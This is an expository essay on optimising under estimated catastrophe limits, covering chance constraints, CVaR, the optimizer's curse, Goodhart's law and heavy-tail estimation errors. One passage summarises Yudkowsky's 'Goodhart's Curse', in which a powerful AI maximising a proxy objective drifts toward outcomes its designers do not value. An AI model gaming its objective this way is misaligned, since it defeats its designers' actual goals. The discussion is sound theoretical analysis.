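# Optimising against estimated catastrophe risk: why limits on rare disasters hold in the model and fail in reality

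## Limits on rare catastrophes and the estimates behind them

A chance constraint permits an action only if the probability of some bad event is at most a stated limit. Such constraints are common where nobody can rule out failure and where a failure would be too damaging to treat as routine. *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Choi, Deo and colleagues, 2026) gives typical limits: structural engineers want failure probabilities below 1 in 10,000 for critical infrastructure, grid planners aim for a roughly 1 in 10,000 chance that supply falls short of demand, and financial institutions keep default rates below 1 in 1,000.

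Nobody can directly observe a probability this small, so an analyst estimates it from past records or simulation, and the decision-maker applies the limit to the estimate. If there is only one possible action, an error in the estimate means that the action is somewhat more or less dangerous than it looked. In most applications, though, the decision-maker also uses the estimates to search many possible actions and chooses the most rewarding one that appears to meet the limit. This search can select an action whose estimated risk is within the limit but whose true risk exceeds it.

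### A choice among K policies

Suppose an operator must pick one of K policies. A policy is a complete rule for running some system, such as a power grid or a delivery robot, and it fixes what to do in every situation. Policy i earns a reward r_i and carries a catastrophe probability p_i. If the catastrophe happens the operator loses 100, and otherwise the operator loses nothing. The operator would like to solve this problem:

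maximise r_i over i = 1, …, K, subject to p_i ≤ ε

with ε = 0.01 in the examples below. But the operator does not know the p_i. For each policy there is only a test record, say 1,000 runs in a simulator, and dividing the number of catastrophes by the number of runs gives an estimated probability, written p̂_i. The figure of 100 is an estimate as well, since somebody had to guess what a disaster that has not yet happened would cost. So the problem that the operator can actually solve has p̂_i where p_i should be.

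### Chance constraint, VaR, CVaR and entropic risk

If a single policy's loss L is 100 with probability p = 0.005 and 0 otherwise, its expected loss is 0.5. We assume for now that these are the true values.

The chance constraint P(catastrophe) ≤ ε holds because the probability, 0.005, is below the limit, 0.01. The check doesn't depend on the size of the loss. Tong, Subramanyam and Rao (2020), in *Optimization under rare chance constraints*, consider this an advantage, since the cost of a rare disaster is often difficult or even impossible to estimate. But it also means that the same limit applies to a policy that would lose 100 in a catastrophe and one that would lose ten million. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, remark that modellers have little guidance on choosing ε, and that when a system can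 fail in several ways, they must also decide whether to limit each one separately or set one joint limit on all of them.

Value at risk (VaR) expresses the same limit in units of loss. At level 1 − ε, it is the smallest amount a such that the loss is at most a with probability at least 1 − ε. The example policy has no loss in 99.5% of outcomes, more than the required 99%, so its VaR is 0. Sarykalin and colleagues show that the loss exceeds c with probability at most ε exactly when VaR is at most c, so a chance constraint is equivalent to a limit on VaR. VaR is also all-or-nothing, and if p rose from 0.005 to 0.011, it would jump from 0 to 100.

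Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, does depend on how large the bad losses are. It is the average loss over the worst share α of outcomes. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that one can compute it by a minimisation:

CVaR = min over a of { a + E[(L − a)+] / α }

Here (L − a)+ is the amount by which the loss exceeds a, or zero if it doesn't. We can think of a as money set aside in advance and 1/α as the charge on each unit of loss that this reserve doesn't cover. For the example policy, with α = 0.01 and a between 0 and 100, the expression is a + 0.005 × (100 − a) / 0.01 = 50 + a/2. This is smallest at a = 0, and a negative a gives a larger value, so the CVaR is 50. The minimising a, here 0, is the VaR. The CVaR is 50 because half of the worst 1% of outcomes are catastrophes with a loss of 100 and the rest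 are runs in which nothing goes wrong.

Sarykalin and colleagues warn that CVaR is not in general the average of the losses beyond VaR, though people often describe it that way. In the example, the CVaR equals neither the average of the losses strictly above the VaR, which is 100, nor the average of the losses at or above it, which is 0.5. The 1999 paper avoided this problem by assuming that losses have a continuous distribution. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the definition to discrete losses such as those in the example. Given a sample of losses, an analyst replaces the expectation in the formula with an average over the sample. Minimising CVaR then often reduces to a linear programme, whereas VaR is much harder to optimise.

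Entropic risk comes from exponential utility, a model of a decision-maker whose dislike of a loss grows exponentially with its size. It is (1/θ) log E[exp(θL)], where L is the loss and θ > 0 measures risk aversion. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (Sadana, Delage and Georghiou, 2024) explains it as a certainty equivalent, the sure loss that such a decision-maker would find exactly as bad as the gamble. Suppose a catastrophe causes a loss of 100 with probability 0.005, and there is otherwise no loss. At θ = 0.1, the catastrophe has a weight of exp(10), about 22,026, against 1 for the harmless outcome, and the entropic risk is 10 × log(0.995 + 0.005 × 22,026), or about 47.1. At θ = 0.01 it is only 0.86, and as θ goes to zero it falls to the expected loss of 0.5. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*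 (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) applies the measure to rewards, with minus signs in the formula, and notes that the literature has not settled on a sign convention.

The CVaR of 50 and the entropic risk of 47.1 happen to be close here, but they respond differently to the size of the loss. If the catastrophe caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the CVaR would rise tenfold to 500, the entropic risk would rise about twentyfold to 947, and the VaR would stay at 0.

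### Risk as a limit and risk as a price

A decision-maker can minimise a risk measure or set a ceiling on it. Rockafellar and Uryasev minimised CVaR among portfolios with at least a given expected return. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, maximised expected return under a CVaR ceiling. The table shows how much this choice can matter for three policies. The last column gives a risk-sensitive objective that penalises the operator by one tenth of the CVaR.

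| Policy | Reward | p | Meets p ≤ 0.01 | CVaR (α = 0.01) | Reward − CVaR/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.005 | yes | 50 | 5 |
| B | 12 | 0.009 | yes | 90 | 3 |
| C | 30 | 0.012 | no | 100 | 20 |

Under the limit on p, the operator chooses B. It is almost twice as dangerous as A, but the limit gives no credit for extra safety once a policy is inside it. Under the objective, the operator chooses C, because the reward of 30 outweighs the penalty for risk. If C were not available, the operator would prefer A to B. An objective of this kind penalises risk at every level, but a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty for any level of risk.

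Replacing the limit on p with a ceiling of 50 on CVaR changes the answer again, and only A passes. Because CVaR is never smaller than VaR, the ceiling guarantees that losses above 50 have a probability of at most 0.01, as the original limit required. But the ceiling is stricter than that limit, since a CVaR of 50 corresponds to p = 0.005. Tong and colleagues therefore describe the CVaR condition as a conservative approximation to a chance constraint.

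Many systems act over a sequence of steps, and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a policy from rewards, has its own standard form of the problem. In a Markov decision process a system moves from state to state, and in each state the policy selects an action that brings a reward and influences where the system goes next. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost for unsafe states or actions and a threshold d. The task is to maximise the expected total reward J_r(π) over policies π while the expected total cost J_c(π) is at most d. Both totals usually give less weight to later steps. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the usual way to solve such a problem, which is to look for

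min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of { J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d) }

The multiplier λ is a penalty per unit of cost, like the one tenth in the table, but the solver keeps raising it while the cost exceeds d. A limit and a penalty can therefore describe the same calculation.

A CMDP limits an expected cost, which is equivalent to limiting a probability only in special cases. If the catastrophe costs 1 and ends the run, and costs are not discounted, the expected cost is exactly the probability of catastrophe, p. If instead every unsafe step costs 1, a policy with one unsafe step in 1% of its runs has the same expected cost, 0.01, as a policy with 100 unsafe steps in 0.01% of its runs, though the first policy is a hundred times more likely to have an unsafe run. Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.01 ensures that at most 1% of runs contain any, but limiting unsafe runs to 1% does not ensure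 that the expected number of unsafe steps stays within 0.01. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that a suitable limit on expected cost can imply a limit on probability without being equivalent to it. Where the tail matters, researchers may limit CVaR instead of expected cost, an option that *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) mentions.

### Sampling error, model error and heavy tails

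Sampling error is the error that comes from having finitely many observations. Suppose the true p is 0.005 and the operator runs the policy 1,000 times. The expected number of catastrophes is 5, but in about 96 of every 100 such tests the count falls between 1 and 9, which gives an estimated probability between 0.001 and 0.009. More runs reduce the error slowly. Increasing the number of runs a hundredfold, to 100,000, cuts the standard error only tenfold, from about 0.0022 to about 0.00022.

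Model error comes from a model of the wrong form or from unrepresentative data, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it. Suppose the simulator leaves out ice storms, which cause half of all real catastrophes. If the true p is 0.01, the simulator's p is 0.005. A million extra runs will bring the estimate closer to 0.005 and narrow the confidence interval around that wrong number.

Unrepresentative data can produce either error, depending on how bad the mismatch is. Bahrami and colleagues study offline reinforcement learning, where the learner must find a good policy from a fixed set of records generated by another policy. For each combination of state and action, they divide how often the best policy would visit it by how often the record-generating policy does. One of their measures of mismatch is the largest of these ratios. If it is 1,000, the relevant cases are scarce in the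 records, but collecting more records will eventually supply them. If the record-generating policy never enters a state that the best policy relies on, the ratio is infinite and no number of records from it will help.

Both errors become more serious when losses can take many sizes and the largest ones matter most. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose two models both put the probability of a loss above 50 at about 1 in 150. In the light-tailed model, the probability decays exponentially, so a loss above 100 has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 and a loss above 200 about 1 in 500 million. In the heavy-tailed model, the probability follows a power law and falls to a quarter each time the size of the loss doubles, so the corresponding figures are about 1 in 600 and 1 in 2,400. Records that contain few losses above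 50 give an analyst little basis for choosing between the two models.

Tails vary in heaviness, and power laws are an extreme case. Choi and colleagues grade distributions by how fast the negative logarithm of the density grows with distance into the tail. It grows with the square of the distance for a Gaussian and in proportion to the distance for an exponential. For a Weibull distribution with shape parameter below 1, it grows more slowly than for an exponential, so the tail is heavy.

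Sarykalin and colleagues explain that historical scenarios often contain too little information about the tail, so practitioners assume a shape for it and calibrate that shape on the data. The assumed shape can be wrong, which is model error, and calibrating it on a handful of extreme observations adds sampling error. They conclude that one should not count on CVaR without a good model of the tail. Entropic risk can involve heavy tails even when the loss L has none. Sadana and colleagues point out that the analyst has to estimate the average of exp(θL), and that exp(θL) is lognormal when L is Gaussian.

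### A guarantee about the model

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* states the CMDP in a form that separates the model from the world. <br>

This 2026 paper writes J_c(π, f) for the expected cost of a policy π if the system behaves according to f. It requires J_c(π, f*) ≤ d, where f* is the system's true behaviour, which the learner does not know. An operator who has only a model f̂ can check only whether J_c(π, f̂) ≤ d. Likewise, for the K policies, the operator wants p_i ≤ ε but can verify only p̂_i ≤ ε.

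If the operator fixes a policy before running any tests, an unbiased estimate of p is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but correct on average. A search, however, selects a policy because its estimates look good, and a policy whose p̂ is too low by luck is more likely to pass the limit. This is an instance of what decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. One response is to require that the limit hold for every distribution in an ambiguity set, a collection of distributions that the operator treats as possible, but the operator usually has to build that set from the same data. How reliable in the real world is a guarantee stated on the model when the operator found the policy by searching that same model, and how quickly does its reliability fall as K grows?

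## Why a chosen option looks better than it is

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision-maker who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate. Choosing the highest estimate is enough to cause this gap, even if none of the individual estimates is biased.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a decision-maker has K options with true values μ_1, …, μ_K. Smith and Winkler define an option's true value as the expected value that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would produce. The decision-maker has only estimates V_1, …, V_K from a more limited analysis. Disappointment with option i is V_i − μ_i. Because the estimates are unbiased, the expected disappointment is zero for someone who chooses option i before seeing any of them.

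Now let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option that is truly best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves the theorem with two comparisons:

V_k − μ_k ≥ V_k − μ_m ≥ V_m − μ_m

The first inequality holds because m is truly best, so μ_m ≥ μ_k. The second holds because k has the highest estimate, so V_k ≥ V_m. Over many repetitions of the study, the right-hand side averages zero, since m is the same option every time and its estimate is unbiased. The average of the left-hand side, which is the disappointment with the chosen option, therefore cannot be negative. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that any chance of a wrong choice makes this average strictly positive.

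The same argument does not work for k, because k depends on the errors and changes from one study to the next. The proof does not require the errors to be independent or their distribution to have a particular shape.

### How large the disappointment is

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options each have a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that all three errors are negative is only one in eight, so the highest estimate is usually above zero, and its average is 0.85. The chosen option is still worth zero, so the expected disappointment is 85% of the standard deviation.

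Options with equal true values are the worst case, because even a perfect analysis could not tell them apart. Smith and Winkler also simulated options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, but a mistake in the simulation made the published figures too low. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced those figures, but the old ones still circulate, including in Ben-Haim's notes.

| Separation Δ | Expected disappointment, 2006 | Corrected, 2007 | Probability of choosing the best option |
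|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

At a separation of 2.0, the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time but still overestimates its value by 0.21 on average. The bias remains even when the best option is picked, because that option is more likely to be picked when its estimate is too high.

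### Choosing the lowest estimated risk

For risk, low numbers are good, and the argument runs the other way. Let j be the policy with the lowest estimated catastrophe probability and b the policy that is truly safest. Then p_j ≥ p_b and p̂_j ≤ p̂_b, so

p_j − p̂_j ≥ p_b − p̂_b

and the right-hand side again averages zero. On average, then, the chosen policy is at least as dangerous as its estimate, and usually more so. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for a decision that minimises average cost in a sample. It uses Jensen's inequality, which implies here that the average of a minimum cannot exceed the minimum of the averages.

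Suppose an operator runs three policies 1,000 times each, and all three have a true p of 0.012, which is above the limit of 0.01. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.0034. The lowest of the three estimates is about 0.009 on average, so the policy that looks safest will typically appear to meet the limit even though all three exceed it.

Since these three policies are equally dangerous, the operator loses nothing by choosing one over another. Gelman (2026), in a blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse*, makes the general point that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and the decision itself may be perfectly good. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomised experiments, likewise separates identifying the best option from estimating how good it is, and finds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's objective. An operator with a chance constraint has to estimate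 how safe the chosen policy is, because even the safest policy may not be safe enough.

### What makes the bias larger

The bias grows with the number of options, from 0.85 standard deviations for three equal options to 1.54 for ten. For equal options it is also proportional to the noise in the estimates. When the true values differ, reducing the noise lowers the bias more than proportionally, because the gaps between options become larger relative to the noise. For three options one standard deviation apart, the bias is 0.54 standard deviations. Halving the noise puts them two standard deviations apart and cuts the bias to 0.21 of the new standard deviation, or about 0.1 of the original one. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern in online experiments, where the bias rises with sampling variability and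 falls as the true effect gets larger.

The bias is smaller when the options share errors. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision-maker then chooses an option whose estimate is too high. If the errors are always the same, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and there is no bias on average. Policies tested on the same simulator will often share errors. This helps little if the simulator leaves out ice storms, because the estimated risk of every policy is then too low even before one is chosen.

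Unequal noise can be more harmful than any of this because it can lead the operator to choose a worse option. Suppose one policy has a true p of 0.005 and has been run 100,000 times, so its estimate is very close to 0.005. Ten other policies have a true p of 0.015 but only 100 runs each. Each of these has a 22% chance of having no catastrophes in its runs, and so an estimate of zero. There is about a 92% chance that this happens to at least one of the ten, in which case an operator who picks the lowest estimate will choose a policy three times as dangerous as the well-tested one. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, which found more generally that if reliability varies enough between options, the one with the best estimate is predictably not the best option.

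### The Bayesian remedy

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior distribution, which expresses what the decision-maker believed about the true values before the study. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior distribution, and the decision-maker ranks the options by their posterior means. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the estimate has a normal error with standard deviation σ, then

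posterior mean of μ_i = α V_i + (1 − α) m, where α = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

So the rule pulls, or shrinks, every estimate towards the prior mean, and it pulls noisy estimates further.

Suppose experience suggests that policies of a certain kind have catastrophe probabilities centred on 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.003. A normal distribution is a rough choice for small probabilities because it allows negative values, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. With 1,000 runs, the error is also about 0.003, so α is about 0.5 and a policy with an estimated probability of 0.006 gets a posterior mean of about 0.008. With 100 runs, the error is about 0.01 and α drops to about 0.08, so a policy with no catastrophes gets a posterior mean of about 0.0092. The policy with 100,000 runs stays at about 0.005, and the operator now chooses it.

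*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains why ranking options by their posterior means removes the bias. A posterior mean is the average true value given the estimates the decision-maker has seen. Those estimates determine which option is chosen, so the average true value of the chosen option, given the estimates, is its posterior mean. The expected disappointment is therefore zero for every set of estimates, and so it is zero overall. Ordinary estimates are unbiased in the sense that they average to the true values when those values are held fixed. This is less useful because the decision-maker has to choose knowing only the estimates. The same article shows that ranking by posterior means also leads to choices at least as good, on average, as ranking by the raw estimates.

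A fresh test of the chosen policy is another way to get an unbiased estimate of its risk, and it doesn't need a prior.

### When the prior or the error model is wrong

The post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends the Bayesian remedy. One reader objected that the adjusted values are only new estimates, so the decision-maker may face the same problem again. The proof above rules this out if the prior and the error model are correct. If they are wrong, the objection holds, because the posterior means then contain errors of their own, and the policy with the lowest posterior risk tends to be one whose risk has been underestimated.

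Ben-Haim asks where the decision-maker is supposed to get these distributions. Suppose the policies in the example are really centred on 0.016, but the operator still assumes 0.01. For an estimate of 0.006, the correct posterior mean is 0.011, which is over the limit, but the operator calculates 0.008 and approves the policy. An estimate that low would be unusual for any one of these policies, but a search of a hundred would more likely than not produce one.

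The spread of the prior matters as well as its centre. People who know little tend to choose a wide prior, but a very wide prior hardly changes the estimates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* treats this as a puzzle, since the Bayesian choice is then almost the same as picking the top estimate, which is biased. The explanation is that the guarantee holds only when the true values are as spread out as the prior assumes, in which case the best option usually stands out and wrong choices are rare. If the true spread is 0.003 but the operator assumes 0.009, α becomes 0.9 and the estimate of 0.006 rises only to 0.0064 instead of 0.008.

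One way around the problem is to learn the prior from data. Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical prior, which shrinks the estimates towards a mixture of a general prior mean and the average of all the estimates. Mudd and colleagues at Meta accept that Bayesian methods are sensitive to the prior, and arguably more so when there has been selection. Their method learns the prior from data and adds a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment. In the fuller version of the paper, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report less bias and better interval coverage than existing methods, in simulations and on Meta's experiments, even when their assumptions were substantially wrong. This is encouraging for a company with many comparable experiments, but an operator worried about a disaster that has never happened has far less data from which to learn a prior.

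Ben-Haim's alternative, which needs no prior, is to set a minimum acceptable result and choose the option that can tolerate the largest error and still meet it. Applied to a limit on risk, the rule ranks policies by (ε − p̂_i)/s_i, where s_i is the expected size of the error for policy i. With ε = 0.01, the well-tested policy scores about 22, and a policy with no catastrophes in 100 runs scores about 1. But this depends on having a good value for s_i. If the operator uses the textbook formula, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) for n runs, a policy with no observed catastrophes has an s_i of zero and an infinite score, so the search selects it.

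A model can also pass the usual checks and still overstate the value of the decisions it recommends. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example with a regularised model, meaning one fitted with a penalty on large coefficients. The model has a small average error and changes little when refitted to a new sample. Using one half of the data to choose decisions and the other half to evaluate them does not help in this example, because the two halves produce nearly the same model with nearly the same mistakes.

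### Goodhart's law and "Goodhart's Curse"

The optimizer's curse is different from Goodhart's law, though people often mention them together. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody relies on it for control. The optimizer's curse can occur without any such breakdown, even when the estimates are exactly as reliable after the choice as they were before it.

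*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term more broadly, for several ways in which optimising a proxy can destroy its relationship to the goal. In what it calls regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. Anyone who selects for a high proxy also selects for high noise, so the goal is predictably lower than the proxy. This is the same effect as the optimizer's curse. Manheim and Garrabrant say that it cannot be avoided with an inexact measure. That is compatible with Smith and Winkler's remedy, shrinkage, which can correct the forecast for the chosen option but does not remove the noise, which can still lead to the wrong choice.

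Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the system into conditions where the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did in the data. Sometimes this happens because the model was too simple. Suppose x measures how heavily a policy loads a power grid, where 1 is the heaviest load on record, and the true catastrophe probability is 0.004x + 0.001x³. An analyst with records from 0 to 1 could fit the line 0.005x, which is off by at most 0.0004 in that range. If reward rises with load and the estimated probability may not exceed 0.01, the operator will pick x = 2, where the true probability is 0.016. More records from the same range would not reveal the problem, and shrinkage designed for sampling error would barely change the estimate.

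In other cases the process or the instrument behaves differently beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an anemometer that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, which changes the relationship between measured wind speed and damage. They also describe causal Goodhart, where the decision-maker's own intervention changes such a relationship, and adversarial Goodhart, where other people with different goals change it. Their paper explains how these failures can happen but does not measure how often they do.

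Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, combined the two ideas and called the result "Goodhart's Curse". He imagines a powerful AI system that maximises a function U, which its designers meant to match their real values V. Even if U is unbiased over ordinary outcomes, a strong search will tend to find outcomes where U is much higher than V. Some of these gaps may be estimation errors that the system would correct as it learned more. Others may come from how the designers defined U, in which case learning more would only make the system better at maximising the wrong thing.

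Yudkowsky argues that such a system could protect itself by avoiding outcomes it is uncertain about only if its uncertainty is large wherever U and V differ. Otherwise, the search will find places where the system is confident and mistaken. The operator with the straight-line model has a similar problem at x = 2 if the reported uncertainty covers only the scatter around the line.

He also accepts that nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions under which Goodhart's Curse applies. For instance, if the proxy and the goal are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the option with the highest proxy value is still the best way to get a high value of the goal, though the result will be less extreme than the proxy suggests.

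## Catastrophes that the data do not contain

An operator who runs a policy n times should expect np catastrophes, where p is the policy's catastrophe probability. In most of the examples so far, np was about 5 or 10, and the estimated probability was wrong by a moderate factor. If p is 0.0001 and n is 1,000, np is only 0.1. In about 90% of such tests, no catastrophe occurs and the estimate is zero. In nearly all the others, exactly one occurs and the estimate is 0.001, ten times the true value. The estimate is still unbiased, because the occasional overestimates balance the many zeros, but no single test can give an estimate between zero and 0.001, where the true value lies.

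### What a clean record shows

A single run avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all n of them do so with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. To find out how large p could plausibly be after a clean record, we can look for the value at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

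For small p, log(1 − p) is about −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This "rule of three" gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who claimed zero mortality in their series of operations.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses contrast agents, which are substances that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had a reaction. The estimated risk is therefore zero, while the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, which is twelve times the risk of the old agent. Even if the new agent were as dangerous as the old one, there would be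 a 78% chance of no reactions in 167 patients, so the report is weak evidence about which agent is safer.

The prior largely determines the single answer that a Bayesian analysis gives. Winkler and colleagues found that priors which statisticians regard as uninformative give 95% upper limits here ranging from 1.8% down to almost zero. They prefer a prior based on the old agent, with a mean of 0.15% and the weight of 28 earlier patients. After the 167 clean cases, the posterior mean is 0.022%. If the same prior mean had the weight of 5,000 patients, the posterior mean would be 0.145%. Nobody can tell from the clean record which weight is right.

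Using the upper limit everywhere is not a safe alternative, because a high estimate of a test's false positive rate makes a real illness look less likely. Winkler and colleagues describe a screening test for newborns that had produced about 13,000 correct negative results before its first positive. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.023% for the false positive rate. At that rate, the baby who tested positive has less than a 2% chance of having the disorder, compared with 5.3% using the posterior mean from the researchers' own prior.

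*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises two further problems. First, pessimism accumulates when an analyst combines several upper limits. If a policy can fail in three ways and none has occurred in n runs, adding the three limits gives 9/n, although the same record supports a limit of 3/n for failure of any kind. Second, people may compare an estimate for one option with an upper limit for another. After 200 runs each, a policy that has failed once has an estimated failure probability of 0.005, while one that has never failed has an upper limit of 0.015. Comparing those two numbers makes the policy that failed look safer.

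### Searching among clean records

Now suppose the limit ε is 0.001 and the operator has run each policy 200 times. A single catastrophe gives an estimate of 0.005, so a policy passes only if it had no catastrophes in its 200 runs. An unsafe policy with p = 0.01, ten times the limit, passes with probability 0.99^200, or about 0.13. If the operator tests 100 such policies, about 13 will pass on average, and the chance that none passes is less than one in a million.

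The test does remove most unsafe policies. Suppose the operator also tests 100 safe policies with p = 0.0005, of which about 90 pass. Unsafe policies are then half of the candidates but only 13% of those that pass, so a random choice among the passing policies would usually be safe. But the operator chooses the policy with the highest reward. If unsafe policies have higher rewards, perhaps because a delivery robot that brakes less finishes its rounds sooner, the operator will choose one of the 13 unsafe policies that passed and take ten times the permitted risk. Every passing policy has an estimated probability of zero, so the estimates give no reason to prefer a safer one.

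The operator could instead require the upper limit, 3/n, to be at most ε. After 200 runs without a catastrophe, this limit is 0.015, so no policy passes. Each policy would need about 3,000 such runs, and more once the operator corrects for having searched across policies. Even a safe policy with p = 0.0005 has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a catastrophe.

The next table varies only how rare the catastrophe is. In every case, the policy's catastrophe risk is ten times the limit, and there must be no catastrophes in 200 runs.

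| Limit ε | True p | Expected catastrophes in 200 runs | Chance that the unsafe policy passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 20 | about 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 2 | 13% |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 98% |

The test almost never passes the unsafe policy in the first row and almost always passes it in the last. More runs would restore the test's power, but the number required grows in proportion to 1/ε. Tong and colleagues consider that many runs impractical for limits such as 10^−6 or 10^−10, even in simulation.

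### Extrapolating from milder events

Analysts who cannot wait for catastrophes usually extrapolate from smaller events, which can greatly reduce the number of samples they need. Blanchet, Zhang and Zwart (2020), in *Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-Tailed Chance Constrained Optimization*, give an example with 15 decision variables and a limit of 0.001, where the standard method needs more than 200,000 simulated scenarios and theirs needs about 2,000. Their method draws scenarios directly from the extreme part of the loss distribution, so it requires a model of that part. Choi and colleagues also reduce the number of samples, for distributions with tails lighter than a power law. Their method depends on a tail index, which describes how fast the tail decays. They say analysts can reliably estimate this index from data.

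A simple example shows what happens if the tail index is wrong. Suppose the size of a shock, Z, follows a power law with tail index a, so that P(Z > z) = z^(−a) for z ≥ 1. An agent chooses an exposure x between 0 and 1 and loses xZ. A loss above 1 is a catastrophe, which has probability P(Z > 1/x) = x^a. More exposure brings more reward, so the agent chooses the largest x that its model allows.

Suppose the probability of catastrophe is x^a, where the agent chooses x. The true a is 2, but the agent has estimated it as 3. The agent sets x = ε^(1/3) so that its estimated probability, x³, equals the limit ε. The true probability is x² = ε^(2/3), which is above the limit because ε is less than 1.

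| Limit ε | Exposure chosen | True catastrophe probability | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−2 | 0.215 | 0.046 | 4.6 |
| 10^−4 | 0.046 | 0.0022 | 22 |
| 10^−6 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 100 |

The error in a is the same in every row, but it does more harm the rarer the event, because the two models' probabilities for a shock larger than z differ by a factor of z. The factor is 2 for shocks above 2 and 100 for shocks above 100, where an agent with a limit of 10^−6 relies on the model's figure. A stricter limit still helps, but less than it appears to. Tightening ε from 10^−3 to 10^−6 reduces the true probability a hundredfold instead of a thousandfold, and an agent that wanted a true probability of 10^−4 would have to set the limit at 10^−6.

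With a true exponent a and an estimate â, the true probability is ε^(a/â). An estimate that is too low makes the agent needlessly cautious, which reduces its reward but keeps the true probability within the limit. If the tail is light, with P(Z > z) = e^(−λz), and the agent overestimates λ by half, the true probability is again ε^(2/3). But an analyst can often learn the decay rate of a light tail from ordinary observations, whereas the true shape of a heavy tail may not be apparent until the observations become extreme.

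If the true exponent is 2 and an analyst fits it by maximum likelihood to only ten shocks, sampling error alone produces an estimate of 3 or more about 14% of the time. With a hundred shocks this almost never happens, but model error can have the same effect in much larger samples. In *Levy-stable distributions revisited*, Weron simulated 10,000 observations from a Lévy-stable distribution, a type often used to model financial returns, with a true tail exponent of 1.8. Two common methods gave estimates of 2.8 to 2.9 because they mostly measured moderately large values, which become rare faster than extreme ones do in such a distribution. If we treat both tails as exact power laws, estimating 2.9 instead of 1.8 makes the actual risk about 33 times the permitted risk at a limit of 10^−4 and about 190 times at 10^−6.

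With a million observations, Weron got a good estimate for the 1.8 case only by using at most the top 0.04% of the sample. *Monte Carlo-based tail exponent estimator* (2012) found in simulations that the Hill estimator, one of the two methods, needs at least a million observations from such distributions. It proposes a method that compares the data with simulated samples and works better in small samples, but the method assumes that the data come from a Lévy-stable distribution.

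### Why missing extremes matter more under heavy tails

An analyst who distrusts extrapolation might use only the recorded losses, which treats any loss larger than the largest record as impossible. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied how much this matters when a catastrophe is a large total of individual losses, such as a year's insurance claims. They compared the true probability that the total exceeds a high level with the probability when the distribution of individual losses is cut off at some point.

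With power-law tails, a very large total usually comes from one enormous loss. A cut-off that removes losses of that size removes the main way the catastrophe can happen. Huang and colleagues prove that if the cut-off is too low relative to the total in question, the estimate misses nearly all of the true probability. With light tails, a very large total usually comes from many losses that are each somewhat above average. Ordinary records contain losses like these, and a much lower cut-off is enough for an accurate estimate.

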